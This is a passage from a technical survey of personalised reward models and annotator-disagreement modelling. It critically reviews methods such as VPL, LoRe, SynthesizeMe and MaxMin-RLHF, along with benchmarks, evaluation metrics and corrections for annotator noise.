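| Mixture | Probability of belonging to each group | A complete reward model for each group |
| Reward-feature model | Positive or negative weights | Trains the language model along with the features |
| LoRe | Non-negative weights that add up to 1 | Blends a few shared reward functions |
| PReF | Positive or negative weights, with a penalty on large ones | Starts from a decomposition of the label grid and chooses the questions |
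| PAL | Ideal point | Scores a response by its closeness to that point |

### Inferring preferences from a few examples

A model can learn during training how to predict a new person's preferences from a handful of comparisons, instead of fitting weights to that person. In variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, one network reads a person's labelled comparisons and outputs a latent code, a list of numbers that summarises their preferences. The reward model takes this code as an extra input. During training the network adds random noise to the code, which forces nearby codes to produce similar rewards. This is meant to help the reward model give sensible scores for codes that did not occur in training.

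Group preference optimisation (GPO) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict preferences for new responses. The transformer takes in numerical representations of earlier responses, together with the preferences for them. GPO was designed for groups, but these preferences can also come from a single person.

Neither method needs any fitting for a new user, so both are fast. However, the network has to learn in advance how to summarise users, and if it was trained on only certain kinds of people, it may summarise someone unusual badly, however many labels they supply. With shared features, by contrast, a new user's comparisons can produce a combination of weights that no training annotator had.

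Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, write the summary in words. Their method takes three steps for each user:

1. A language model guesses which of two responses the user preferred and explains why. The method discards the explanations that came with wrong guesses. It repeats this with ten random selections of comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some of the user's other choices.
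2. A language model writes a short description of the user, called a persona, from these explanations.
3. With the persona in its prompt, the model repeats the first step to select the most informative past comparisons.

The persona and the selected comparisons then go into the prompt of a language model that judges new pairs. A user can read the persona and spot mistakes, which isn't possible with a latent code. But a correct guess doesn't confirm its explanation, because a random guess between two responses is right half the time. When ten versions are tried on only a few choices, one can also do well by chance. If all ten guessed at random on three choices, at least one would get all three right about 74% of the time.

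Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a simplified, one-layer transformer that takes a person's comparisons as input examples. For each comparison, it computes the difference between the features of the two responses, with a sign that shows which one the person chose. It then averages these differences and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix to estimate the person's weights.

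With a single feature that differs by 1 in every pair, someone with weight w produces an average of tanh(w/2). Weights of 1, 2 and 4 give averages of 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96. Multiplying these by 2.16 recovers the first weight but gives 1.65 and 2.09 for the others. The person with a weight of 4 chooses the option with the higher feature value 98% of the time, but the model predicts 89%. With several features, the distortion can differ from one feature to another, so the model may also predict the wrong winner. Sun and colleagues prove that this error can persist even with unlimited examples and perfect training.

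They conclude that adapting to a new person from binary labels is "fundamentally impossible", but their proof covers only a model that applies one fixed linear step to the average. If the comparisons cover all the features, different weights produce different averages, so unlimited labels from one known person determine that person's weights, and logistic regression would find them. Anonymous data presents a different difficulty because the labels come from different people.

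Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes. They assume that people gather evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences lead to fast decisions. Code a choice as +1 or −1. In this model of decision-making,

score gap = ½ × (average choice) / (average response time)

A gap of 1 gives an average choice of 0.46 and an average time of 0.23 in the model's units, while a gap of 2 gives 0.76 and 0.19. Dividing average choice by average time gives 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the ratio is proportional to the gap.

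Sun and colleagues tested this on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, and left a small group of them out of training. Given 16 past choices, the model predicted this group's choices with 63.1% accuracy without response times and 70.5% with them. With four past choices, the figures were 58.1% and 60.5%. The method could fail for AI answers, since a slow choice may just mean that one answer took long to read. The formula also uses averages over several people with the same preferences, whom the developer would have to identify first. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably in practice.

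All these methods need choices from the person whose preferences they predict. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses the person's past writing or activity instead, and trains a small model to pick the candidate that shares the most wording with what the person actually wrote. This measures resemblance to the person's own text, but people often ask a chatbot for something they would not have written themselves.

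### Results on people's own comparisons

Bose and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with a pooled model. Their TL;DR dataset, from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, contains choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. They kept the 40 annotators with at least 50 labels, trained on 20 of them and held out the other 20. For PRISM, they trained on 643 annotators and held out another 643. The table shows how often each model predicted the held-out annotators' choices.

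| Dataset | Labels from each training annotator | Labels from each held-out annotator | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 100 | 50 | 60.0% | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| TL;DR | 150 | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | About 4 | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

On TL;DR, LoRe's lead over the pooled model shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each training annotator supplied 50 more labels. The pooled model improved by 4.3 points and LoRe by half a point. Some of LoRe's initial lead may therefore have come from learning more efficiently from a small dataset rather than from modelling individual taste. Each worker had about 4,000 labels, half of them available for training, so a pooled model could have used far more data. The pooled model also did not use the 50 labels from each held-out worker. Adding them to its training data would make the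 comparison fairer.

The results had a standard deviation of about 1 to 1.5 points over 20 random splits, so the 2.4-point lead on TL;DR is suggestive but not large. All the splits used the same 40 workers, so this variation cannot measure how much the results would change with other workers.

The ten-point gain on PRISM from about four labels is larger than the gain on TL;DR from 50, and VPL and PAL did worse than the pooled model on the same held-out people. PAL's accuracy fell from 70.8% on known annotators to 59.0% on held-out ones, while LoRe's stayed at 71.0%. LoRe may have found features whose weights can be estimated from four choices, or it may have learned a better description of what people have in common. A control could distinguish these explanations by giving each held-out person the average weights of the training annotators, or weights fitted to somebody else's choices. If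 accuracy stayed near 71%, the gain would have little to do with the individual.

Ryan and colleagues built a harder test, PersonalRewardBench, from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed chatbots. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, had GPT-4o-mini select prompts that seemed to leave room for personal taste, and kept only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. This left 131 Chatbot Arena users with a median of 7 comparisons, and about 720 PRISM users with a median of 22. They held out half the users. The table shows accuracy with the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama.

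| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no information about the user | 53.7% ± 4.1 | 52.8% ± 1.2 |
| Judge with demographic details | – | 54.1% ± 1.2 |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe prompt | 61.6% ± 4.0 | 55.2% ± 1.2 |
| GPO | 56.7% ± 4.1 | 56.5% ± 1.2 |
| VPL | 54.9% ± 5.7 | 58.2% ± 1.8 |
| PAL | 56.7% ± 5.8 | 54.2% ± 1.7 |

SynthesizeMe improved the judge by about eight points on Chatbot Arena and two on PRISM. The Chatbot Arena estimates are too uncertain to rank most of the methods. VPL led on PRISM, but comparing it with the uninformed judge doesn't show how much knowing the particular user helped. VPL, GPO and PAL had trained on other users' choices, so they could also learn what users generally like.

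The PRISM intervals may also be too narrow. A user who rated four responses in one turn contributes six pairs, which are not independent. An interval of ±1.2 points is about what some 6,000 independent comparisons would give, but the test group had only 378 people.

The persona did not always improve SynthesizeMe's accuracy. With the largest Llama model (70 billion parameters), past comparisons alone raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 56.7% to 62.0%. The persona alone lowered it to 53.7%, and combining the two gave 62.0% again. Personas did help with the eight-billion-parameter model. Demographic details raised accuracy on PRISM by 3.3 points for the smallest model but not at all for the largest. As with ratings of single texts, a person's past labels seem more reliable than a description of the person.

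Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether 28 volunteers preferred a personalised model's responses. They had learned the model's features from language models playing people, but fitted each volunteer's weights to 15 comparisons the volunteer made. Each volunteer then chose 15 times between GPT-4o's standard answer and a version adapted to them. They chose the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

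This result is encouraging because the volunteers were new and the model had only 15 labels from each. But the rewriting could have made the answers better for most people, whatever their individual preferences. Showing each volunteer an answer adapted to a different volunteer would test this. If those answers also won 67% of the time, the gain would not come from adapting to the individual.

### Why a personal model may gain so little

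Apart from LoRe on PRISM, the gains on held-out people are mostly a few percentage points. Weak differences between people and a shortage of labels could each explain this, and each makes the other's effect worse. Suppose there are two equally common groups with opposite preferences on every pair, so that a pooled model is right half the time. The table shows how often a model could predict someone's next choice after working out their group from past labels.

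| How often people choose their own group's favourite | After 4 labels | After 50 labels | If the group were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53% | 58% | 60% |
| 80% | 74% | 80% | 80% |

Four labels are nearly enough when preferences differ sharply, so a large gain on PRISM is possible in principle. If the differences are weak, four labels add three points, and even perfect knowledge of the group would add only ten. On TL;DR, gains were small even with 50 labels per held-out worker, so a shortage of labels doesn't fully explain them. Weak differences are a more plausible explanation, because the workers were paid to apply the same instructions about what makes a good summary, which probably narrowed the range of preferences.

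Having few labels from each person causes a further problem when the model has many features. If someone has made seven comparisons and there are ten features, some set of weights will usually explain every choice, whatever the person chose. Choosing between the sets of weights that fit then requires some basis other than the comparisons. Ryan and colleagues call the practical side of this problem preference attribution. A person may have picked a response because it was shorter, warmer or more accurate, and a single choice doesn't show which.

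A penalty on the weights helps, but how well it works depends on what it pulls them towards. PReF's penalty pulls them towards zero, so the model predicts 50% for every pair when it has no labels from a new person. If the penalty instead pulled them towards the average weights of the training annotators, the model would start close to a pooled model and move away from it as that person's labels accumulated. The same kind of shrinkage protects estimates of an annotator's offset.

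Random error also limits how accurate any model can be. If someone repeats a share S of their choices when asked again, and is equally consistent on every pair, the best possible accuracy is

(1 + √(2S − 1)) / 2

Someone who repeats 80% of their choices can be predicted correctly at most 89% of the time. Without repeat labels on these pairs, it is impossible to tell whether a model with 66% accuracy is missing a lot of individual taste or is already close to the limit. The filter in PersonalRewardBench makes this harder to judge, because pairs on which five language models disagree may be ones where people's tastes differ or ones where the responses are so similar that people choose almost at random.

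In PRISM and Chatbot Arena, each person also wrote their own prompts, so people differ in their topics as well as their tastes. If one user asks about religion and another asks for recipes, a model may learn that the first prefers cautious answers and the second detailed ones, even though both might want the same answers to the same prompts. Such a model can predict each user's choices well on their usual topics but fail on new ones, so the results can make personal models look better than they are. Different prompts can also hide real differences in taste, because the users never judge the same responses.

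PReF's starting step needs labels from several people on the same pairs, which PRISM doesn't have. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to generate the missing labels, and they call for a large dataset in which several people judge the same pairs. LoRe can train on PRISM without this overlap because it compares pairs through their text. But its result then depends on the assumption that responses with similar representations appeal to the same tastes, even when they answer unrelated questions.

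## Testing a model of annotators

A test should resemble the way the developer plans to use the model. A content filter with a fixed pool of jurors has to predict how known people would judge new comments. A chatbot that adapts to new users has to predict the choices of people who supplied no training data. The following procedure covers both cases:

1. Hold out the items, the people or both, depending on which will be new when the model is in use.
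2. Train simpler models on the same labels for comparison.
3. Score the predictions for each person, then average over people and within groups.
4. If a decision will depend on how opinion divides, compare the predicted splits with the observed ones.
5. Estimate how well a perfect model would score, given the number of annotators and how consistent they are.

### What to hold out

In these grids, x marks a training label, t a test label and a dash a label that the developer leaves out:

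```
         New items   New people   Both new   Missing labels
         a b c d     a b c d      a b c d    a b c d
item 1   x x x x     x x x t      x x x -    x t x x
item 2   x x x x     x x x t      x x x -    x x x t
item 3   x x x x     x x x t      x x x -    t x x x
item 4   t t t t     x x x t      - - - t    x x t x
```

A test on held-out items suits the content filter, and Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning this way. A test on held-out annotators measures how well a model predicts new users' opinions of a fixed set of items, such as a company's standard replies. The adaptive chatbot needs a test in which both the items and the annotators are new. If its model requires a few past labels from each user, the developer can give the model some of a held-out annotator's labels and test it on the rest.

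The last grid suits someone who wants to complete a partly filled dataset. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) used this kind of split to compare 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. They kept at least one training label for every text and every annotator, and tested on 5% of the labels. A model can do well on this test by learning what other people said about the same text, which it can't do when the text is new.

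Related labels should stay on the same side of the train-test split. If someone ranked three responses A, B, and C, and the training data contain their preferences for A over B and B over C, predicting that they prefer A to C is too easy.

### What to compare the model with

Three simpler models help to show what a per-annotator model has learned:

| Comparison model | What it means if the per-annotator model does no better |
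|---|---|
| Pooled model | It has learned nothing useful about differences between people |
| Pooled model plus an offset for each annotator | It has learned only how high or low each person tends to rate |
| Model that receives the text and the annotator's traits | Knowing the individual adds nothing to knowing their traits |

In pairwise comparisons, each person's offset cancels, so a more useful baseline would add one simple preference per person, such as a weight on length, to the pooled scores. Every model being compared should also receive the same past labels from each new person. Otherwise, the per-annotator model may perform better only because it had more data.

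### Scores for each person and group

For categories, the usual score is accuracy, the share of a person's labels that the model predicted correctly. For ratings, it is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings. A single overall figure can hide large differences between people. Suppose the model correctly predicts 90% of one annotator's 1,000 test labels, but only 60% of the 10 labels from each of nine others. The accuracy over all labels is 87.5%, but the average accuracy per person is 63%.

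Scores for individuals need enough test labels to be reliable. The jury-learning test set had only about two labels from each of 11,262 people, which is far too few to identify the people whom the model predicts badly. Group averages are more reliable, but small groups may still have too few labels. Only 54 of the annotators in that test set were conservative Hispanic men. At the average rate, they would have supplied about 120 labels. Because labels from the same person aren't independent, a developer should calculate uncertainty by resampling people, not labels.

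Lowmanstone and colleagues found that their algorithms had significantly higher squared error when predicting the labels of people who disagreed more often with others about the same text. This is a reason to report results by person, but it doesn't show that the algorithms overlooked minority opinions. Careless annotators also disagree with others, and no model can predict random answers well.

The study found no significant evidence that algorithms did worse for people who had labelled fewer texts. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who share little data won't get worse predictions, but their test was not well suited to showing this. It adjusted for the number of test labels from each person. Those labels were a nearly random 5% of the total, so people with many test labels usually also had many training labels, which makes the effect of training labels hard to isolate.

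### Scores for a predicted split

Suppose five annotators rate a comment as 0 (not toxic), 1 (somewhat toxic) or 2 (very toxic). Three choose 0 and two choose 2, so the observed split is 60%, 0% and 40%. If q_k is the observed share for answer k and p_k is the predicted share, three common measures are:

- Cross-entropy: the loss that training on soft labels minimises
- Manhattan distance: Σ |p_k − q_k|
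- Wasserstein distance: how much of the predicted split would have to move to match the observed one, multiplied by how far it would have to move along the scale

The table compares four predictions. To calculate accuracy and absolute error, it gives each annotator the answer with the highest predicted share.

| Predicted split | Majority right? | Accuracy | Absolute error | Cross-entropy | Manhattan | Wasserstein |
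|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90%, 5%, 5% | Yes | 60% | 0.8 | 1.26 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| B: 45%, 5%, 50% | No | 40% | 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| C: 60%, 35%, 5% | Yes | 60% | 0.8 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Exact: 60%, 0%, 40% | Yes | 60% | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

Prediction A gets the majority right but barely accounts for the two people who found the comment very toxic. It has the same accuracy and absolute error as the exact split, because both give everyone a 0. Prediction B describes the division of opinion much better, even though it gets the majority wrong.

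Predictions A and C have the same Manhattan distance, which ignores the order of the answers. The Wasserstein distance is lower for C because C puts much of its misplaced share at 1, only one point from 2. The Wasserstein distance is therefore better suited to rating scales, provided the steps are about equally large.

Cross-entropy also ignores the order of the answers, and it penalises C for putting 35% on an answer that nobody gave. Even a prediction that matches the split exactly has a cross-entropy of 0.67, while both distances are zero. Predicting 0% for an answer that someone gave makes the cross-entropy infinite. These properties make cross-entropy awkward to interpret, but it has an advantage when there are few annotators, as the next example shows.

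### How well a perfect model would score

The observed split is only an estimate of how the population would divide. If 62% of people prefer response A and five random people compare it with response B, the share who choose A has a standard error of

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 5) = 0.22

A model that correctly predicts 62% will therefore often look wrong:

| Annotators per pair | Standard error of the observed share | Average Manhattan distance of a perfect model | How often most annotators choose B |
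|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 28% |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 11% |
| 101 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1% |

A developer can correct for this if the score is the squared difference between the predicted and observed shares. If the true share is p and there are n annotators, the average squared difference is

(prediction − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

The second term is sampling noise. If s is the observed share, s(1 − s)/(n − 1) estimates this noise without bias, so the developer can subtract the estimate from each squared difference and average the results over many items. With five annotators and a true share of 62%, the noise averages 0.047. The corrected error is then near zero for a prediction of 62% and near 0.032 for a prediction of 80%.

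The Manhattan distance can be lower for a wrong prediction than for the correct one. If 10% of people object to a comment, five random annotators will include no objectors 59% of the time. Predicting that nobody objects gives an average Manhattan distance of 0.20, while the correct prediction of 10% gives 0.24. A developer who chose models by this score could therefore pick one that misses small minorities. Cross-entropy and squared error are lowest on average when the model predicts the true share, however few annotators there are, so it's worth reporting one of them alongside the Manhattan distance.

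For individual predictions, as the previous section explained, the limit depends on how consistently people repeat their own answers.

### Correcting for inconsistent annotators

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, addressed that inconsistency before some of them developed jury learning. They score a classifier against each annotator's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if they judged the item many times without remembering their earlier answers. For a yes-or-no label, the method works as follows:

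1. Estimate f, the chance that a label differs from the annotator's primary label. If people contradict themselves on a share r of repeat labels, then r = 2f(1 − f), so f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
2. Correct the observed split. A share p becomes (p − f) / (1 − 2f), or zero if p is smaller than f.
3. Draw ten labels for each item from the corrected split.
4. Compare the classifier's prediction with each of the ten labels.

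The researchers applied this to 1.8 million online comments. Most had too few repeat labels to estimate f for each comment, so they calculated it for groups of comments with similar splits. Where 55% to 60% of annotators had called a comment toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives an f of about 0.18. With that f, a 60–40 split becomes about 65–35.

Their headline result is a fall in ROC AUC from 0.95 to 0.73, but the two figures describe different classifiers. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a toxic comment above a non-toxic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best published model scored 0.95 against majority labels. The 0.73 belongs to a hypothetical "oracle" that always predicts the majority label and so would score 1.0 against those labels. The researchers also trained a real classifier, whose score fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

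Most of the fall comes from testing against individual opinions instead of majority labels. The oracle scores 0.70 against the uncorrected individual labels, and removing the estimated noise raises this to 0.73. A second way of estimating f, which uses patterns across annotators and needs no repeat labels, gives a corrected score of 0.81, so the correction depends considerably on how the noise is estimated. On a task with clearer answers, choosing which sense of a word a sentence uses, the oracle's accuracy is 98.7% before the correction and 99.7% after it.

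The oracle's accuracy is the best that any classifier could achieve, because predicting the majority label matches the most annotators' labels. Gordon and colleagues describe its ROC AUC of 0.73 the same way, but that isn't a ceiling for classifiers that give graded scores. Suppose nobody objects to half the comments and 40% of people object to each of the others. The oracle calls every comment non-toxic, so its ROC AUC is 0.5. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who object would score 0.81.

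The researchers checked the method on 2,662 cases where an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times, treating each person's most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction moved the measured accuracy 27% closer to the value obtained with these labels, and the ROC AUC 36% closer. But it can remove real minority opinions, because it uses one value of f for all comments with similar splits. If f is 0.1, a 10% minority disappears from every comment in the group, even where the same people would give the same answer every time.

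### The LeWiDi 2025 competition

Leonardelli and colleagues ran one track for predicting how annotators split and one for predicting individual labels, both on the same four datasets. They dropped cross-entropy, a measure used in earlier editions, because it behaved counterintuitively. They scored predicted splits by Manhattan distance on the irony and inference datasets, where answers are categories, and by Wasserstein distance on the sarcasm and paraphrase datasets, where answers are ratings. They scored individual labels with the error measures given earlier for Opt-ICL and DeMeVa.

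The table compares the best system with a baseline that gives the same prediction for every item, based on the most frequent answer in the training data. Lower scores are better.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Split, baseline | Split, best | Individual, baseline | Individual, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 1.17 | 0.75 (Opt-ICL) | 0.239 | 0.156 (Opt-ICL) |
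| Irony, yes or no, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | 0.52 | 0.42 (Opt-ICL) | 0.316 | 0.289 (Opt-ICL) |
| Paraphrase, rated −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 3.23 | 0.98 (twinhter) | 0.362 | 0.080 (twinhter) |
| Inference, three labels | 500 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.23 (twinhter) | 0.345 | 0.124 (twinhter) |

Opt-ICL came first overall in both tracks, followed by DeMeVa and twinhter, a BERT-based model that takes a text and information about one annotator as input. The three best overall systems in the split track all predicted individual labels and added them up, which suggests that modelling individuals can also help predict a population.

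On individual irony labels, only Opt-ICL did significantly better than the constant prediction, and its lead was small. The gains were much larger on paraphrase and inference, but those datasets had just four annotators, who also wrote a short explanation of each label. The three leading systems used these explanations. An explanation often makes the label obvious, but it is normally available only after the annotator has answered, so a system that reads the explanations for test items has an easier task than one that must predict reactions to a new text.

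The best irony score for splits, 0.42, is also closer to perfect than it looks. Even a model that knew every true share would not score zero, because each post had only about five annotators on average. With exactly five, it would average 0.24 if every share were 10% and 0.35 if every share were 30%. The team PromotionGo tied with Opt-ICL on this track after training its models to minimise absolute error, which matches the Manhattan distance. As the earlier example showed, training this way can lower the score without making the predicted shares more accurate.

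The choice of measure can also change which model looks best. In *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025) compared five annotator-aware models on the competition's four datasets. The models' ranking changed with the measure, and even on a single measure, no model was best on all four datasets.

The only official baselines were the constant prediction and random guessing. Without a pooled text model or a baseline that predicts each annotator's usual answer, the results don't show how much of the systems' improvement over the baselines came from understanding the text, learning people's rating habits or learning their opinions. Every annotator in the test data was also in the training data, so the results also don't show how well the systems would predict new people's answers.

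### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify the response that suits a particular user. It uses 2,830 questions from different users, covering art and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. Each question came with a rubric, a list of points the user wanted an answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash, a language model, wrote one response that followed the rubric and another designed to avoid it.

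| Part of the benchmark | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Questions and users' earlier posts | People |
| Rubrics | The needs that users had stated, with human checks |
| Both responses | Gemini-3-Flash |
| Which response counts as better | The instructions to Gemini-3-Flash, with human checks |
| Quality of answers chosen with a reward model | Qwen2.5-32B, another language model |

Five annotators divided the responses between them and scored each from 1 to 5. Gemini-3-Flash rewrote the responses they criticised. The preferred responses averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 for following the rubric in the three subject areas, and the rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49. The annotators were not the users who had asked the questions, so their scores are evidence that a response covered the listed points, but not that the user would have chosen it.

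Ma and colleagues say that the responses in each pair differ only in how well they suit the user, but their own scores show a difference in general quality too. On society and culture, the preferred responses averaged 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. A reward model that recognises helpful answers can therefore pick the right response in some pairs without knowing anything about the user.

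The best reward model was Gemini-3-Flash, which had also written the responses. Without any information about the user, it picked the preferred response 72.4% of the time on art and entertainment, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society and culture. When it received the rubric, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, which shows that the pairs are easy to judge once the user's wishes are explicit. The scores without the rubric mainly measure how far a user's wishes overlap with what people generally want from an answer.

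To test personalisation, the researchers also gave some reward models a description of the user. On lifestyle questions, the description raised the accuracy of a Bradley–Terry model with eight billion parameters from 57.5% to 60.3%, but lowered the accuracy of one with three billion parameters from 71.2% to 68.6%. The smaller model was more accurate without the description than the larger one was with it, so comparing different models wouldn't show the effect of personalisation.

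Ma and colleagues then checked whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is in practice. For each question, a small chatbot wrote 16 answers, each of six reward models chose one, and Qwen2.5-32B scored the chosen answers against the user's rubric. The rank correlation between the reward models' benchmark accuracy and the scores of their chosen answers was 0.26, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. When they used the reward models to train the chatbot, the correlation was 0.37. The correlations for the two parts of PersonalRewardBench, Ryan and colleagues' earlier test, were 0.14 or less.

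Six models are too few to support the researchers' claim that their benchmark is a faithful predictor of practical performance. With six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The model with the highest benchmark score was also the best both at choosing answers and at training the chatbot. But the model with the lowest score, an accuracy of about 54%, came second at both.

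The judge, Qwen2.5-32B, adds further uncertainty. It agreed with the human annotators on which response followed the rubric better in 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but one response in each pair was written to ignore the rubric. The 16 answers from one small chatbot probably differed much less, and agreement on the easy pairs doesn't show how reliably the judge can rank such similar answers.

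## Length, sentiment and simulated annotators in place of people

Many experiments on learning from people who disagree use synthetic labels instead of human ones. Some choose the preferred response by a rule, such as "the shorter response wins". Others use simulated annotators, which are reward models or prompted language models that label pairs in place of people.

With a proxy, researchers know the right answer in advance. If they create two groups of annotators, they can count the mistakes a method makes in sorting them. They can't do this with real annotators, because nobody can check whether the groups the method finds exist. Proxy labels are also cheap to produce in large numbers. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to generate more than a million comparisons, far more than PRISM's 1,500 participants supplied.

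Researchers can also directly set how much simulated annotators disagree, which they can't do with a panel of real people. Barreto and colleagues set the probability p that a simulated person likes each of 13 text features. Two simulated people differ on a feature with probability 2p(1 − p), so on average they differ on 6.5 of the 13 features at p = 0.5 and on 2.3 at p = 0.9.

### Film reviews and the worst-off group

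In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews for two simulated groups. The majority group, which supplied 80% of the comparisons, wanted positive reviews, so a sentiment classifier picked the winner in each pair. For the minority group, which supplied the other 20% and wanted short reviews, the shorter one won.

After training with a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. Chakraborty and colleagues then gave each group its own reward model and trained GPT-2 to maximise

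min over groups u of (average reward r_u of the responses) − β × (distance from the original model)

where β sets the strength of the usual penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lower average reward and trains the chatbot to raise it. The resulting reviews were both positive and short.

An example with invented scores shows why the two methods choose differently. Suppose a single reward model gives positivity a weight of 0.8 and brevity a weight of 0.2:

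| Review | Positivity | Brevity | Weighted score | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glowing and long | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Warm and fairly short | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The weighted score narrowly favours the long review, while the worst-off rule clearly favours the short one. The majority gives up little, because a review can be both short and positive. If the minority wanted negative reviews instead, every gain for one group would be a loss for the other. The worst-off rule would then choose a lukewarm review with a positivity of 0.5, which neither group wants.

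Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a single reward model must fail groups with different preferences. Assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features of a response. Let η be a group's share of the population, ε the total variation distance between the two groups' choice probabilities, and D a limit on the size of the features. The weights that fit the pooled data then differ from the group's own weights by at least

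ε(1 − η) / 4D

1 − η is 0.8 for a group with 20% of the population and 0.2 for a group with 80%, so the guaranteed error is four times as large for the minority. More labels cannot remove this error, because they only bring the pooled model closer to the average.

The worst-off rule also needs rewards that are comparable between groups, which pairwise comparisons alone cannot provide. In the film-review test, the researchers knew both scoring rules and could put them on a common scale. With human annotators, someone would have to decide how many fewer words are worth a given rise in positivity.

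### GPT-4 in the role of 80 annotators

For a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to label pairs of responses as users with contrasting preferences. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The researchers first trained single reward models on different mixtures of two groups and measured how often each model predicted the groups' choices:

| Majority users per minority user | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
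|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy has already occurred when it is outnumbered two to one. At ten to one, the model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than chance. A developer could easily miss this, because average accuracy over all users barely changes, from 68.6% with equal groups to 68.9% at ten to one. Chakraborty and colleagues report a fall in total accuracy from 68.6% to 56.8%, but their total gives the two groups equal weight regardless of size.

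The table also suggests that the groups shared many preferences. When two groups disagree on a pair, a single model can match only one of them. If both groups judged the same pairs, the model's accuracies on the two groups can add up to at most 1 plus the share of pairs on which the groups agree. With equal numbers, the accuracies add up to 1.37, so the groups would have to agree on at least 37% of pairs.

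The researchers used a version of expectation–maximisation to infer which group each user belonged to. It assigns each user entirely to the group whose reward model best explains their choices, and after four rounds it had placed every user correctly. But the groups were equal in size and the researchers had set the number of groups to two in advance, so the test doesn't show whether the method would find a minority outnumbered ten to one.

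The same caution applies to the trained chatbots. GPT-4 compared their answers with those of the original model, Tulu 2, on 50 prompts. For the minority groups in three such experiments, chatbots trained with the worst-off method won an average of 57% of the time, against 45% for those trained with a single reward model learned from groups in a ten-to-one ratio. But the worst-off method seems to have learned its rewards from groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model learned from equal groups, which led to wins 53% of the time. Each average covers 150 comparisons and has a standard error of about four points, so the difference between 57% and 53% could be due to chance.

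### When the minority is very small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, reran the film-review test with smaller minorities. They found that MaxMin-RLHF needs a minority share of about 20% for the two groups to do roughly equally well. A smaller minority supplies fewer labels, so its separate reward model becomes unreliable, and training a chatbot on that model's scores doesn't help the minority.

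As a remedy, they learn features from everyone's labels and give each group its own weights on them, much as LoRe does for individuals. They derive error bounds that shrink with 1/√N_u for separate reward models, where N_u is the number of labels from group u, and with 1/√N for shared features, where N is the total. With 10,000 labels and a 1% minority, 1/√N is a tenth of the minority's 1/√N_u. This comparison overstates the benefit of sharing features for very small groups, because the majority's labels can improve the features, but the minority's weights on them can be learned only from its own labels.

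Their new experiments reversed the roles in the film reviews. The majority wanted short reviews, and the minority gave positivity a weight of 70% and brevity 30%. In a second task, solving school mathematics problems, the majority valued brevity (80%) and correct answers (20%), while the minority valued guiding questions (80%) and correct answers (20%). The table shows the minority's average score:

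| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Training on the true rewards gave 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for mathematics. Sharing features helped at every tested proportion on reviews and at the three smallest proportions on mathematics, but MaxMin did better on mathematics at 15% and 20%. The mathematics result is plausible because a group with enough labels of its own has less to gain from other people's labels.

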